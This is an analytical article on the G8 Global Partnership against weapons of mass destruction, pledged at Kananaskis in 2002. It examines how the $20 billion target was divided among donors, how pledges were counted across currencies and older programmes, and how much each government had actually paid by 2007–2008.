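# The G8 Global Partnership: how the $20 billion pledged in 2002 was shared and how much was paid

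## The 2002 promise and the weapons it was meant to secure

Through the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction, governments pay to secure or destroy dangerous weapons and materials in other countries. The leaders of the Group of Eight, or G8 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), launched it on 27 June 2002 at their summit in Kananaskis, Alberta, Canada. They promised to raise up to $20 billion over ten years and to begin in Russia. The United States intended to supply half.

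Russia had inherited most of the Soviet Union's arsenal and could not afford to look after it. In *A Progress Report on 10 + 10 Over 10* (2003), the printed record of a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing in October 2002, Senator Joseph Biden put Russia's military budget at roughly $7 billion a year. The promised $20 billion equaled nearly three years of that budget. Larson (2002), a US under secretary of state, justified the funding to Congress by arguing that it did not serve American interests to leave Russia alone to choose between meeting its people's basic needs and destroying chemical weapons or surplus plutonium.

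### What Russia inherited

The Soviet Union had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons when it broke up in late 1991, according to *Nuclear Weapons in Russia*, a briefing for the US Congress (Woolf, 2002). Some were in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had sent all their warheads back to Russia by the end of 1996. Finished weapons were probably better guarded than the rest of what the Soviet Union left behind. General Eugene Habiger, a former head of US Strategic Command, had no serious concerns after touring Russian storage sites in 1997 and 1998, though he saw only the sites for long-range weapons.

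Fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium, is the hardest part of a nuclear weapon to produce. *G-8 Leaders Agree to Fund Threat Reduction Programs* (Boese 2002) estimates that Russia had more than 1,000 tonnes of the uranium and at least 150 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium. Much of it was in research institutes and other facilities that had relied on closed cities and armed guards, a system that decayed along with the state that ran it. Woolf describes sites with no fences, monitors or alarms, and others that had switched off their alarms to save on electricity. Some sites could not pay their guards. By 2002, after a decade of American help, only 40% of the Russian facilities that held nuclear material had received any security improvements, and only half of those, or one facility in five overall, had complete systems.

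It is less clear how much had leaked. Nuclear material from the former Soviet Union turned up repeatedly on the European black market in the 1990s. Most of it was too impure for a weapon, but Woolf reports that in several cases it could have helped a state trying to build one.

Russia also had about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agent at seven sites. The Arms Control Association's 2007 review, *Kananaskis at Five*, counts more than four million artillery shells of nerve agent in that stock and calls the security around it lax and antiquated. Senator Richard Lugar, who had twice visited the depot at Shchuch'ye, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that it held 1.9 million shells and warheads, the smallest of which fitted easily into a briefcase. Russia had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1997 and had until April 2007 to destroy its stock. It had warned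 the other parties that it would need foreign money to do so. When the Kananaskis summit took place, it had not yet opened its first destruction plant.

The retired submarines posed a slower danger. Russia had taken 198 nuclear-powered submarines out of service by the end of 2006. Many had spent years afloat at their moorings in the Arctic and the Sea of Japan with reactors and spent fuel aboard, and some were leaking. American law made the work harder to share out because it allowed the Pentagon's programme to pay for dismantling only submarines that carried strategic missiles, 41 by Lugar's count. When the director of a shipyard near Murmansk told Lugar that he wanted to scrap 150 general-purpose submarines, Lugar had to answer that the United States would not pay for any of them.

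Lastly, tens of thousands of scientists and engineers had worked on Soviet weapons, and their salaries had collapsed or stopped. A government or terrorist group that could not steal a weapon might be able to hire someone who knew how to make one.

### American threat reduction before 2002

Threat reduction means paying to secure, destroy or convert another state's dangerous weapons, materials and expertise. The United States began large-scale threat reduction after the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, when it seemed that nobody might control the Soviet arsenal. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar sponsored the law authorizing this work, which the Senate passed by 86 votes to 8, according to the Cato Institute. The law let the Pentagon use $400 million from its own budget to help the Soviet Union and its successors destroy, transport and safeguard weapons, according to the U.S. Department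 of Defense.

The emergency measure became a standing programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* puts the Pentagon's part at $300 million to $400 million a year until 1998. The Department of Energy added a programme to secure and account for nuclear material, and the State Department supported science centres that paid former weapons researchers to do civilian work. By 2005, these efforts together had grown to a little over $1 billion a year (Woolf, *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*, 2005). Lugar credited the work up to 2002 with destroying about 6,000 warheads and hundreds of missiles, bombers and submarines.

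Some members of Congress always opposed the aid. Their main argument, which Biden summarised at the 2002 hearing without endorsing it, was that money is fungible, so when the United States pays to scrap Russian weapons, Russia can spend what it saves on new ones. But if Russia would have left the shells in their sheds without American help, the aid freed up very little Russian money.

Between 1992 and 2002 the United States provided over $7 billion for this work in the former Soviet Union, while the other members of the G7 (the G8 without Russia) together provided under $1 billion. John Bolton, the under secretary of state who helped to negotiate the Partnership, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the administration wanted "more equitable burden sharing", meaning a fairer division of the cost among governments.

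### What the leaders agreed

Kananaskis was the G8 leaders' first summit since the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to the G8's *The Kananaskis Summit Chair's Summary*. The fear that terrorists might obtain a Russian weapon gave the subject new urgency. Early in 2002, President George W. Bush had proposed to the other governments that the United States provide $10 billion over ten years and that they together provide another $10 billion. Officials called this formula "10 plus 10 over 10".

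The pledge in the G8 leaders' statement begins, "We will commit to raise up to $20 billion to support such projects". "Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, and the leaders promised only that they would commit to raise the money. The statement does not mention the 10-plus-10 split, which comes from American announcements such as the White House's *Fact Sheet G-7/8 Kananaskis Summit Day Two* (2002). Even there, the United States only "intends to provide half".

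Observers gave slightly different accounts of who owed the second $10 billion. Boese assigned it to the six other G7 countries and said outsiders were invited to help. Butler, in *G8 10 Plus 10 Over 10*, added the European Union and Russia. The difference matters because any money Russia spent on its own weapons and counted towards the target reduced the amount other governments had to provide.

For the United States, the formula meant continuing to spend about $1 billion a year. Bolton explained that the administration had projected its existing spending forward for a decade. The other G7 members had averaged less than $100 million a year between them, so matching the American half would require roughly a tenfold increase. Kirton (2025), in *Looking Back at Canada's 2002 G8 Kananaskis Summit*, lists the whole $20 billion among the "new monies" that the summit mobilised, but about half of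 that was a continuation of existing American spending. The American promise still had some value, because Congress voted the money year by year and attached conditions to it. Lugar complained at the hearing that new projects had stopped on 1 October 2002 because legislators could not agree to renew a waiver.

The statement names four priorities: destroying chemical weapons, dismantling retired nuclear submarines, disposing of fissile materials (converting them into a form that is hard to use in a bomb) and finding work for former weapons scientists. According to Bolton, President Vladimir Putin cared most about chemical weapons and general-purpose submarines. Biological pathogens are not among the four, although Lugar put them second on his own list of ten priorities. Russia was at the time refusing to let foreigners into four of its military biological institutes. The statement's priorities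 seem to reflect what Russia would allow as well as what the donors feared.

Two further texts accompanied the promise. The first is a set of six principles in which the G8 asked all countries to strengthen the treaties against proliferation, account for and secure dangerous items, protect the buildings that house them, police borders against smuggling, control exports, and reduce stocks of material so that there is less to steal.

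The second text governs the projects, and it mattered more to the money. Its nine guidelines set out what an agreement between a donor and a recipient should contain:

- monitoring, auditing and access for donors to the work sites;
- high standards of safety and environmental care;
- milestones, with the option to suspend or end a project that misses them;
- use of the aid for peaceful purposes only;
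- exemption of the aid from taxes and duties;
- open procurement, as far as security allows;
- protection of donors and their contractors from liability claims;
- privileges and immunities for donor officials;
- protection of sensitive information and intellectual property.

Most of the nine elements describe what Russia would have to grant. Several donors had already tried to work there but failed to get satisfactory terms on tax, liability or access, so money from before 2002 was still unspent. The statement says agreements should include the elements "as necessary", which leaves room for bargaining. Bolton was firmer, calling them "bare minimums" without which governments could not defend the spending to their parliaments.

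### How the Partnership worked

Bolton told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the governments had decided before the summit not to create a new organisation or a common fund for the Partnership, and that each country would essentially run its own programme. He said this was because each government knew best how to get money through its own political system, and because each had its own worries. Japan was worried about the submarines in the Pacific, while others cared more about chemical weapons or fissile material. A donor would therefore choose a project, negotiate an agreement with Russia, hire contractors and pay them.

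Large pledges were probably easier to win because each government could show its voters results of its own, such as dismantled submarines or a weapons destruction plant. But nobody had to pay for the work that no donor chose. Germany, for example, did not want to help dispose of plutonium, and in 2002 American officials could already see a shortfall there that no other donor had offered to fill.

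The leaders did not agree on a formula for shares. Their statement says only that countries would contribute "according to their respective means". It provides for an annual review but sets no yearly instalments and no penalty for a government that falls short. When Biden asked whether the United States might raise its own contribution, Bolton did not rule it out, but he said "We didn't say 15 + 5" and wanted the allies' half first.

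Officials coordinated the partnership. A group of senior officials first met in Ottawa in September 2002, and the Global Partnership Working Group took over the expert work from 2004. According to the G8's (2004) annual report on the initiative, the working group's tasks were to review projects, look for gaps and overlaps, discuss new members and keep a consolidated list of each donor's activities, which the members agreed to publish. The group could point out gaps but had no money to fill them. It left the details to specialists where they already met elsewhere. Donors to chemical weapons projects, for instance, compared notes alongside meetings at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague.

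In practice, the donors sometimes worked together. Several paid into a shared fund for nuclear clean-up in north-west Russia, managed by the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. Others used piggybacking, in which a smaller donor pays into a project that a larger donor already runs under its own agreement with the recipient. Canada had no agreement with Russia in the early years, so it signed a memorandum with the United Kingdom and paid for a railway line at Shchuch'ye through the British programme.

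Any country could join as a donor if it accepted the Kananaskis documents. Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland did so in 2003, and Australia, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Ireland, New Zealand and South Korea in 2004. Ukraine applied in January 2003 to become a recipient alongside Russia, and the Arms Control Association says it entered in 2006. The Partnership has since expanded beyond the former Soviet Union and now has over 30 members, according to the Mulroney Institute.

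### From pledge to payment

Many governments ran separate programmes, and the amount they gave can be measured in at least three ways. A pledge is a government's public statement of how much it will provide over the whole period. A commitment is money the government has assigned to a named project or programme, whether or not it has been spent. An expenditure is money that has gone out to contractors, funds or partner governments. Official documents use these terms inconsistently. The leaders at Kananaskis made a pledge when they said they would "commit to raise" money, and the G8 report of 2004 introduces its list of national pledges as commitments.

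Suppose a government pledges in June 2002 to give $70 million over ten years to dismantle Russian submarines. That would pay for ten submarines at about $7 million each, the Arms Control Association's figure for 2007. The government has not yet paid any of the money.

Its diplomats then spend two years negotiating with Moscow over tax, liability and who may enter the shipyard. Meanwhile, its parliament approves a first $28 million. That money becomes a commitment only in 2004, when the agreement comes into force and the ministry assigns it to a specific project, covering four named submarines at one shipyard.

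The contract pays $7 million for each submarine once an inspector confirms that it has been cut up. By the end of 2005, two of the ten have been cut up and the contractor has received $14 million. Work on the third stops because the yard has nowhere to put the spent fuel, so eight still have to be finished. Three officials of the same government could then truthfully put its contribution at $70 million, $28 million or $14 million.

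## What counted as a pledge

By June 2004, governments had promised the Partnership about $19 billion, according to the Government of Canada's *Global Partnership Program* (2005), a report to the Canadian parliament. How close that is to the $20 billion target depends on how one reads "up to", which exchange rate one uses, whether old programmes count, and whether Russia can be a donor to its own disarmament.

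Lists of the pledges disagree. In January 2003 a British minister, Mike O'Brien, gave Parliament a list in the currencies donors had used for their pledges (Hansard, *Global Partners Agreement*). The Canadian report has another, also in the original currencies. GPWG (2008), the working group's yearly compilation, has an entry from each donor, and several donors give their total there. The most convenient list is in the *2007 Final Compliance Report* by the G8 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that graded governments on their promises. It converts every pledge into dollars at both 2002 and 2007 rates, but it seems to be wrong about France and Britain.

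The table below uses each donor's own figure where there is one, and otherwise the figure from the other governments' lists. The last two columns are in millions of dollars, converted at the Research Group's exchange rates of about $0.94 to the euro in 2002 and $1.35 in 2007.

| Donor | Pledge over ten years | At 2002 rates | At 2007 rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $10 billion | 10,000 | 10,000 |
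| Russia | $2 billion | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Germany | up to €1.5 billion | 1,400 | 2,030 |
| European Union | €1 billion | 941 | 1,350 |
| Italy | up to €1 billion | 941 | 1,350 |
| France | up to $750 million | 750 | 750 |
| United Kingdom | up to $750 million | 750 | 750 |
| Canada | up to C$1 billion | 637 | 917 |
| Japan | a little over $200 million | 200 | 200 |
| Norway | €100 million | 94 | 135 |
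| Sweden | €10 million plus $20 million | 29 | 34 |
| Netherlands | €24 million | 23 | 33 |
| Denmark | €17 million | 16 | 23 |
| Finland | €15 million | 14 | 20 |
| Switzerland, Australia, South Korea, New Zealand, Czech Republic, Poland | from CHF15 million (Switzerland) down to $10,000 a year (Poland) | 25 | 25 |
| **Total** | | **17,820** | **19,617** |

For most of the six smallest donors, the dollar amounts come from a table in a U.S. House committee's papers, which used May 2005 exchange rates. Belgium and Ireland reported projects worth €8.2 million and €3.5 million in 2008 but no overall pledge. The thirteen countries that joined after Kananaskis promised less than $0.3 billion together, so they hardly affect the total.

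### Ceiling or floor

The leaders' pledge of "up to $20 billion" set no minimum, but some readers took the figure as a minimum. *10 Plus 10 Doesn't Add Up* (Wolfsthal, 2005), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, described a commitment "to spend at least $20 billion". In the same year the PIR Center, a research institute in Moscow, asked officials and outside experts whether governments had treated the $20 billion as a "floor" and not a "ceiling". 75% said they had not, according to *The Global Partnership* (Wintrol, 2006).

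The national pledges have the same loophole. Italy's entry in the GPWG tables reads "up to € 1 billion over 10 years", and France and Britain also put "up to" before their totals. Canada's report describes the Canadian pledge as up to C$1 billion and the German one as up to €1.5 billion. These five pledges come to about $4.5 billion at 2002 rates, or four-fifths of what the European Union and the G7 members other than the United States had offered. Among the larger pledges, only Japan's comes close to stating a minimum, at "a little more than $200 million" in the U.S. House of Representatives table.

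A government that promises up to €1 billion and pays €300 million has therefore kept its promise. Adding up these maximums gives a maximum total, but people quoted it as a forecast. They could easily lose the words "up to" when copying the figures. The Canadian report includes them when it discusses Canada's pledge but omits them from its list of pledges a few pages later.

Governments had some reason for caution, since in 2002 they did not know what the projects would cost or whether Russia would accept them. In two agreements from November 2003, Italy allocated €360 million to work on submarines and another €360 million to a chemical weapons plant at Pochep. The second agreement still awaited ratification in 2008. Even if Italy had carried out both in full, it would have had to spend more than a quarter of its €1 billion pledge on other work. Half of Japan's pledge was for disposing of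 Russian plutonium. The whole pledge counted towards the total, although the G8 reported in 2005 that governments had still not concluded the multilateral framework for the plutonium programme.

### Dollars or euros

The target was in dollars, but several donors promised euros or Canadian dollars. Between 2002 and 2007 the dollar lost about 30% of its value against the euro, so the euro pledges became worth much more in dollars.

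The G8 Research Group lists pledges of €1 billion each from France, Italy and the European Union, €1.5 billion from Germany, €750 million from Britain, C$1 billion from Canada, $200 million from Japan and $2 billion from Russia. Germany's pledge was worth $1.4 billion at the 2002 exchange rate and $2.03 billion at the 2007 rate. Together, the eight pledges were worth $7.8 billion at 2002 rates and $10.2 billion at 2007 rates. They were therefore $2.2 billion short of the $10 billion target for the second half of "10 plus 10" in 2002, and $0.2 billion over it in 2007. On these figures, the fall of the dollar accounts for the whole increase, since no donor on the list had promised anything more.

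But did France, Germany and Britain really pledge in euros?

Britain made its pledge in US dollars. In *2002 Statement on the G8 Summit in Canada*, Blair (2002) announced that the United Kingdom planned to commit "up to $750 million". The government repeated the figure in the House of Lords that July (Hansard, 2002), and Britain's 2008 entry is still in US dollars. The Research Group gives the correct number but in the wrong currency. Britain budgeted most of the money in pounds, for example £10 million a year for submarines and £70 million over the decade for plutonium. When the dollar weakened, the same amount in pounds met more of the pledge.

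Germany's pledge is harder to determine because its 2008 entry gives no total. Wintrol and the U.S. House of Representatives table both put it at $1.5 billion. The British and Canadian lists, which are meant to use the currency of the pledge, put it at €1.5 billion. The best evidence is a remark by Rüdiger Lüdeking, a German arms control official, reported by the Research Group. He said in January 2008 that Germany had spent almost €750 million, nearly half of its Kananaskis commitment. That fits a pledge of €1.5 billion, whereas €750 million would have been about two-thirds of $1.5 billion at 2007 exchange rates.

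France's own entry in 2008 lists its pledge as up to €525 million, with "750,000 USD" beside it in a table that gives figures in thousands. The euro figure looks like a conversion of the round dollar figure at about $1.43 to the euro, which suggests that France pledged $750 million. However, the British list of 2003 and the Canadian list both give €750 million. They may not be independent, because the Canadian report took some of its information on other donors from British reports. It is also possible that France promised €750 million in 2002 and restated the pledge in dollars once that had become cheaper. None of these governments' lists supports the Research Group's figure of €1 billion.

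Here is the second half of the formula under each reading, in billions of dollars. It covers Russia, the European Union and the G7 members other than the United States.

| Reading of the pledges | At 2002 rates | At 2007 rates |
|---|---|---|
| G8 Research Group's list | 7.8 | 10.2 |
| France ($750 million), Germany ($1.5 billion) and Britain ($750 million) all in dollars | 7.7 | 8.8 |
| France and Britain in dollars, Germany in euros | 7.6 | 9.3 |
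| Britain in dollars, Germany in euros, France at €750 million | 7.6 | 9.6 |

The third row has the best support. On that reading, the dollar's fall reduced the gap from $2.4 billion to $0.7 billion, and the later donors' $0.3 billion was not enough to close it. If all three countries had pledged in dollars, exchange rates would have contributed only $1.1 billion and the shortfall in 2007 would have been $1.2 billion. The Arms Control Association, which put the G8's initial pledges at about $16 billion, also listed the weak dollar among the reasons the total seemed to be approaching the target by 2007.

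The dollar's fall against the euro did not lead to more disarmament. A German pledge of €1.5 billion pays for the same amount of German equipment whatever the dollar is worth. But the $20 billion target was worth fewer euros in 2007 than in 2002, and so were pledges made in dollars. At the 2002 rate, France would have needed about €800 million to provide $750 million, but by its own 2008 figures €525 million was enough, about a third less.

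### New money or old

Under the guidelines that the G8 adopted at Kananaskis, donors could count existing programmes towards the pledge as well as additional money, meaning spending that would not have happened without the pledge. The guidelines state that "all funds disbursed or released" after the announcement would count, regardless of when or why a government decided to spend them. Spending on a programme that had been running since 1992 could therefore count in full from the day after the summit, even though the guidelines are for "new or expanded cooperation projects", which suggests that the money had to be additional. Donors could also offer debt exchanges, in which a creditor typically cancels part of what Russia owes it and Russia spends the money on agreed projects instead.

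According to Bellona, a Norwegian environmental organisation, Wolfsthal asked whether the Europeans would count everything they were already spending on debt relief and environmental aid, or whether their billions were new money. He said it was too early to tell.

The donors' entries for 2008 suggest that some pledges contained much more new money than others. The European Union had committed €955 million to projects, of which €598 million was for the safety of nuclear installations in Russia, Ukraine, Armenia and Kazakhstan. Much of that €598 million came through Tacis, an EU aid programme launched in 1991. Nuclear safety was within the Partnership's remit, but the Union would probably have spent a good part of this money anyway. Canada, by its own account, started from a "nominal" programme in 2002, so nearly all of its C$1 billion would have been new money.

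Some donors went further and listed money from before the summit:

- Germany included €50 million for the chemical weapons plant at Gorny, where its work ran from 1995 to 2003, and noted that part of the sum came from budgets earlier than 2002.
- Denmark's total of €18.3 million includes about €7 million from 2000 and 2001. Only one entry, of €1 million, carries a note that it came after Denmark joined.
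- Belgium listed plutonium studies going back to 1999.
- South Korea gave two totals, $2 million since it joined and $8.8 million since 1998.

France, by contrast, did not count the €31.4 million it had given before 2002 to the fund for a new shelter over the Chernobyl reactor. The working group let each country report in its own format, so nobody applied a common rule. But the identifiable money from before the summit probably comes to less than $100 million, which would barely change a total of nearly $20 billion.

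The American half, which continued existing spending for a decade, matters far more. The Government of Canada puts earlier American spending at about $7.9 billion over twelve years, or $660 million a year. The promised $1 billion a year was about 50% more than that average, but no more than the United States was already spending by 2002. It was also well below what some Americans thought necessary. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reported that Sam Nunn, in welcoming the pledge, recalled that a bipartisan task force under Howard Baker and Lloyd Cutler had called the year before for a threefold increase in threat reduction.

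There is a decent case for counting this money anyway, since Congress could have cut it in any year. Wintrol names inconsistent American funding among the causes of delay at the Shchuch'ye plant, where the United States was the main foreign donor. A president who has publicly promised other heads of government $10 billion will find it harder to let a programme lapse, and Wolfsthal thought the public commitment was new. Excluding old programmes would also penalise the countries that started first. In mid-2005 Gorny was the only chemical weapons destruction plant operating in Russia, and it had destroyed more than 900 tonnes with German help that began long before Kananaskis. It would make little sense to deny Germany credit for that help while crediting another country for a plant it had not yet built.

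The argument against counting old spending is that the leaders were announcing a larger effort, and a total that is half old spending cannot show an increase. Without the United States and Russia, the remaining G7 and European Union pledges come to $5.6 billion at 2002 exchange rates. If the other G7 members had kept spending at their earlier pace, they would have spent nearly $1 billion of that over the decade anyway, so a little under $5 billion would be additional. That is roughly a quarter of the announced $20 billion, and it assumes that every donor pays up to its ceiling. Subtracting the European Union's older programmes would lower the figure further.

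The American promise had value because it made cuts less likely, but it should not count as an extra $10 billion. Its value depends on how likely Congress was to make deep cuts without it, which nobody can observe. Using the $20 billion to show how much governments will add in response to a new danger overstates the amount several times over.

### Russia's own $2 billion

Russia's pledge was the second largest, and all of it was for work on Russia's own weapons. The G8 treated this pledge like any other, and its 2005 report mentions 32 submarines that Russia was dismantling "as part of its $2 billion contribution to the Global Partnership".

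The objection is that the Chemical Weapons Convention already obliged Russia to do much of this work, so Russia was largely promising its partners what it had already promised every other party to the Convention. The G8 statement also gives each country "primary responsibility" for its own obligations, and a later sentence repeats this for Russia by name.

The objection does not apply to the submarines, because the Convention does not cover them. It is unclear how much of Russia's pledge was for submarines. The G8's 2005 wording includes them in the $2 billion, but in its 2008 entry Russia assigned the full $2 billion to chemical weapons and another $669 million to submarines, while still giving its total pledge as $2 billion. Counting only the submarine money would reduce Russia's contribution from $2 billion to about $0.7 billion.

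Russia's contribution can be defended as a pledge, because its legal duty to destroy the weapons did not provide the money for a destruction plant. Russia had warned from the start that it could not finance the work alone, so budgeting money for it was a real change, and in 2005 Russia increased the amount substantially. The donors also had reason to want Russia to contribute. A Russian share gave Moscow a stake in finishing the projects and partly answered the complaint in Congress that foreign aid merely freed Russian money for new weapons.

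These are good reasons for asking Russia to pay, but its payments were still not part of the help it received. The other donors counted what they spent in other countries. In 2000 the United States and Russia had each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium, and the American entry for 2008 lists $168 million under Russia for this programme. If the United States had also counted the cost of disposing of its own 34 tonnes, the other governments would presumably have objected.

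Whether Russia is counted affects the total more than the exchange rate does. On the best-supported reading of the pledges, leaving Russia out reduces the second half of the formula from $7.6 billion to $5.6 billion at 2002 rates, and from $9.3 billion to $7.3 billion at 2007 rates. This also seems to explain why the totals quoted in the middle of the decade differed so much. Wintrol reported that the donors' official estimate of June 2005 was $3 billion short of $20 billion, or about $17 billion. The U.S. House of Representatives table from May 2005 shows $17.1 billion without Russia and $19.1 billion with it, so the official estimate probably left Russia out.

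The House table's approach, which lists Russia on a separate line and gives two totals, is the least misleading. The larger total is useful for seeing how much money was promised for the work. But the Americans had proposed the Partnership to share a cost they had been paying almost alone, and the smaller total is the right one for judging whether it did that.

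## What each donor paid

By the middle of 2007, halfway through the ten years, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union had together paid about a quarter of what they had pledged. The United States had paid a little over a third of its $10 billion, and Russia had spent its whole $2 billion on its own weapons. By the spring of 2008, the other seven donors had paid about a third of their pledges. The best total for the end of the decade is $21 billion, but it counts money that governments had allocated, whether or not they had paid it.

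The payment figures are much less reliable than the pledge figures. A donor's total combines dozens of payments by several ministries. Each government decided for itself which payments to include, from what date, and when to count money as spent, so some of the apparent differences between donors are only differences in bookkeeping.

### The first three years

In early 2006 Wintrol could find no comprehensive accounting of what the donors had paid, only reports from individual countries. Germany had spent the equivalent of $206.5 million by 2005. Wintrol put the German pledge at $1.5 billion, which would make this 14% of the total, but Germany had probably promised €1.5 billion, which would make it about 11%. A government paying in equal yearly instalments would have paid 30% by the middle of 2005.

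Japan appeared to have paid a much smaller share in Wintrol's figures, $6.9 million of its $200 million pledge, or 3.5%. GPWG (2007), the working group's tables for that year, lists ¥794 million for a pilot project in which Japan scrapped one submarine and improved the shipyard. At 115 yen to the dollar, that is also $6.9 million. By March 2007 Japan had paid another $30.5 million to the new shelter at Chernobyl, the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear security fund and the science centre in Moscow. Wintrol's figure probably leaves out all payments of this kind. The tables do not date them, so Japan's share in 2005 could have been anywhere from 3.5% to 19%.

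Alexander Kharichev, secretary of Russia's State Chemical Disarmament Commission, also complained that foreign governments had declared about $1.3 billion for destroying chemical weapons but Russia had received less than $200 million (Interfax, *U.S. to donate Russia up to USD420m for WMD scrapping in 2005*). By his figures, Russia had received about 15% of the declared sum.

A recipient's count will normally be lower than the donors' count, because part of the money never enters the recipient's accounts. France signed a contract for a waste incinerator with its own nuclear company, Areva, as well as the Russian shipyard. Italy had a company owned by the Italian state manage its submarine programme. Canada's running costs and other project-related expenses made up 11% of its total by March 2008. But such costs are too small to explain a gap of $1.1 billion, most of which was probably money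 that the donors had promised for later years or had not yet managed to spend.

The PIR Center's 2005 poll supports the same conclusion but adds little evidence. Roughly 80% of the officials and outside experts who answered saw a significant gap between the pledges and the money arriving in Russia. Wintrol describes the poll as informal and gives neither the number of respondents nor the split between officials and experts, so it is unclear whether the 80% represents a dozen people or several hundred, or whether Russians and donors disagreed. The result also doesn't show that donors were behind schedule, because three years into a ten-year programme there would have been a large gap even if every donor had been paying on time.

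### Halfway through

The most quoted figures for the midpoint come from *Global Partnership against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction*, a chapter of the G8 Research Group's 2007 compliance report. It lists the pledges alongside contributions "as of June 2007", taken from the working group's tables. The table below keeps those contributions but uses the best-supported figure for each pledge. The last two columns update the record from the working group's 2008 tables (GPWG). Where a government gave no total, the figure is the sum of its individual projects.

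| Donor | Pledge | Reported by June 2007 | Share of pledge | Reported in 2008 | Share of pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $2 billion | $2.018 billion | 101% | $3.16 billion | 158% |
| European Union | €1 billion | €502 million | 50% | €635.5 million | 64% |
| United States | $10 billion | $3.66 billion | 37% | $4.84 billion | 48% |
| United Kingdom | up to $750 million | £118 million | 31% | $426 million | 57% |
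| Canada | up to C$1 billion | C$288 million | 29% | C$395 million | 40% |
| Germany | up to €1.5 billion | €414 million | 28% | €535 million | 36% |
| France | up to $750 million | €108 million | 19% | €82 million | 15% |
| Japan | a little over $200 million | $7.5 million | 4% | about $52 million | 26% |
| Italy | up to €1 billion | €29.7 million | 3% | €27 million | 3% |
| **All except Russia and the United States** | **$7.3 billion** | **$1.9 billion** | **26%** | **$2.6 billion** | **35%** |

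The conversions use the Research Group's 2007 exchange rates of $2 to the pound and 120 yen to the dollar. The disputed pledges barely affect the result for June 2007. If France pledged €1 billion and Britain €750 million, as the Research Group reports, the seven donors had paid 24% instead of 26%.

The seven had paid about a quarter of their ceilings, according to the tables the G8 published in June 2007. An even pace would have produced 50% by that month, but the payments in the tables stop earlier. American spending runs only to September 2006, 51 months after the summit, when an even pace would have given 43%, so the United States was about six percentage points behind. Canada was nearly 20 points behind in March 2007, when its figure ends. Large construction projects also start slowly, so there was no reason to expect equal instalments. Even so, the seven would have had to pay about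 three times as much in the second half of the decade as in the first to reach their ceilings.

The United States spent more than the other seven combined. By September 2007 it had committed $5.57 billion and spent $4.84 billion, $1.2 billion of it in the previous twelve months. The Department of Defense accounted for $2.31 billion, the Department of Energy for $2.15 billion, and the State Department and other agencies for the rest. The largest item, at nearly $1.1 billion, was better security for Russian nuclear material and warheads, together with radiation detectors at the borders. Destroying long-range missiles, bombers and submarines in Russia had cost $572 million, and the chemical weapons programme had cost the same amount.

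The European Union had the best record of the seven donors only because it counted spending on the safety of civil nuclear installations in Russia and its neighbours, work that largely continued an older aid programme. This work accounted for €311 million of the €502 million the Union had spent by 2007. Without it, the Union had spent €191 million, or 19% of its pledge, by 2007 and €242 million, or 24%, by 2008.

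Germany had spent most of its money on scrapping submarines and on a store for their reactor compartments at Sayda Bay, near Murmansk (€246 million), and on destroying chemical weapons (€218 million). Lüdeking's figure of almost €750 million is well above the €535 million of German expenditure in the 2008 tables. He was probably counting commitments as spending, since commitments up to the end of 2007 come to about €768 million. The Research Group printed his figure a few pages after its own figure of €414 million without trying to reconcile them.

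Canada paid fairly steadily. It spent C$108 million on scrapping twelve submarines, the last of them in a joint project, and about C$97 million on the chemical weapons plant at Shchuch'ye. It also committed C$100 million to a second chemical weapons plant, at Kizner, and C$65 million to the plutonium programme. Together these two commitments made up a sixth of its pledge, but it had spent none of that money by March 2008.

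A wider count probably explains most of Britain's rise from 31% to 57% of its pledge between the 2007 and 2008 tables, the largest rise of any donor. In 2007 Britain gave no total, and the Research Group's £118 million is roughly the sum of the individual projects. In 2008 Britain gave a total of $426 million, but its individual projects, excluding Chernobyl and including the management costs given in notes, had grown by less than £20 million ($40 million). The new total roughly adds up if it also includes the €84 million that Britain had committed to the Chernobyl funds, of which the 2007 tables included only £15 million. Britain may have paid more by 2007 than anyone realised, but it did not spend $190 million in the following year. Without the effect of the wider count, the seven donors had paid about 33% of their pledges by 2008.

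The Research Group's figure for Japan is too low because it covers only the payments in yen, which were for submarines. With the dollar payments, Japan had contributed about $38 million by March 2007, or 19% of its pledge, roughly the same as France. It was still slow to scrap submarines, the work it had advertised most. In September 2006 a Japanese minister announced ¥20 billion, about $174 million, to scrap five submarines. By March 2008 Japan had spent ¥1.6 billion on submarines, half of it on the pilot project.

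That explanation does not apply to Italy. It planned to spend €44 million on submarines in 2006 but spent €14 million. Dismantling of the first Italian-funded submarine was finished only in January 2008. Italy had also given €33 million to the Chernobyl shelter since 1997, which it left out of its expenditure column. Counting all of that money, including payments made before the Partnership existed, would raise Italy's share from 3% to 6%.

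### The smaller donors

The countries that joined after Kananaskis mostly kept up with their pledges, and some had already met them by 2008:

- Australia had paid all of its A$10 million into a Japanese submarine project.
- The Netherlands had paid €23.8 million of €24 million, although up to €5.7 million of that went to Chernobyl under a contribution dating from 1997.
- Finland had paid €13.3 million of €15 million.
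- Switzerland had paid €8.8 million, close to the whole of its CHF15 million.
- Norway had paid €70 million of €100 million.
- New Zealand had paid $2 million, more than twice the pledge it had made by 2005.

Paying was easier for the smaller donors because most of their pledges could be paid in a few transfers, and a country that contributed to a larger donor's project could count the money as spent on the day it sent it. Norway's record is more impressive because it ran many of its own projects in the Russian Arctic and had still paid 70% of its pledge in about five years. If the seven large donors had matched Norway's rate, they would have paid about $5.1 billion by 2008 instead of $2.6 billion. But all the smaller donors together had contributed only about $0.2 billion, so paying promptly made almost no difference to the total.

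### Grades and payments

The Research Group's grades, which run from -1 for no compliance to +1 for full compliance, are a poor guide to how much of its pledge each donor paid. In the 2007 report, Germany received +1 after paying 28% of its pledge, while the European Union received 0 after paying 50%. Italy also received 0, after paying 3%. Japan was the only member to receive -1.

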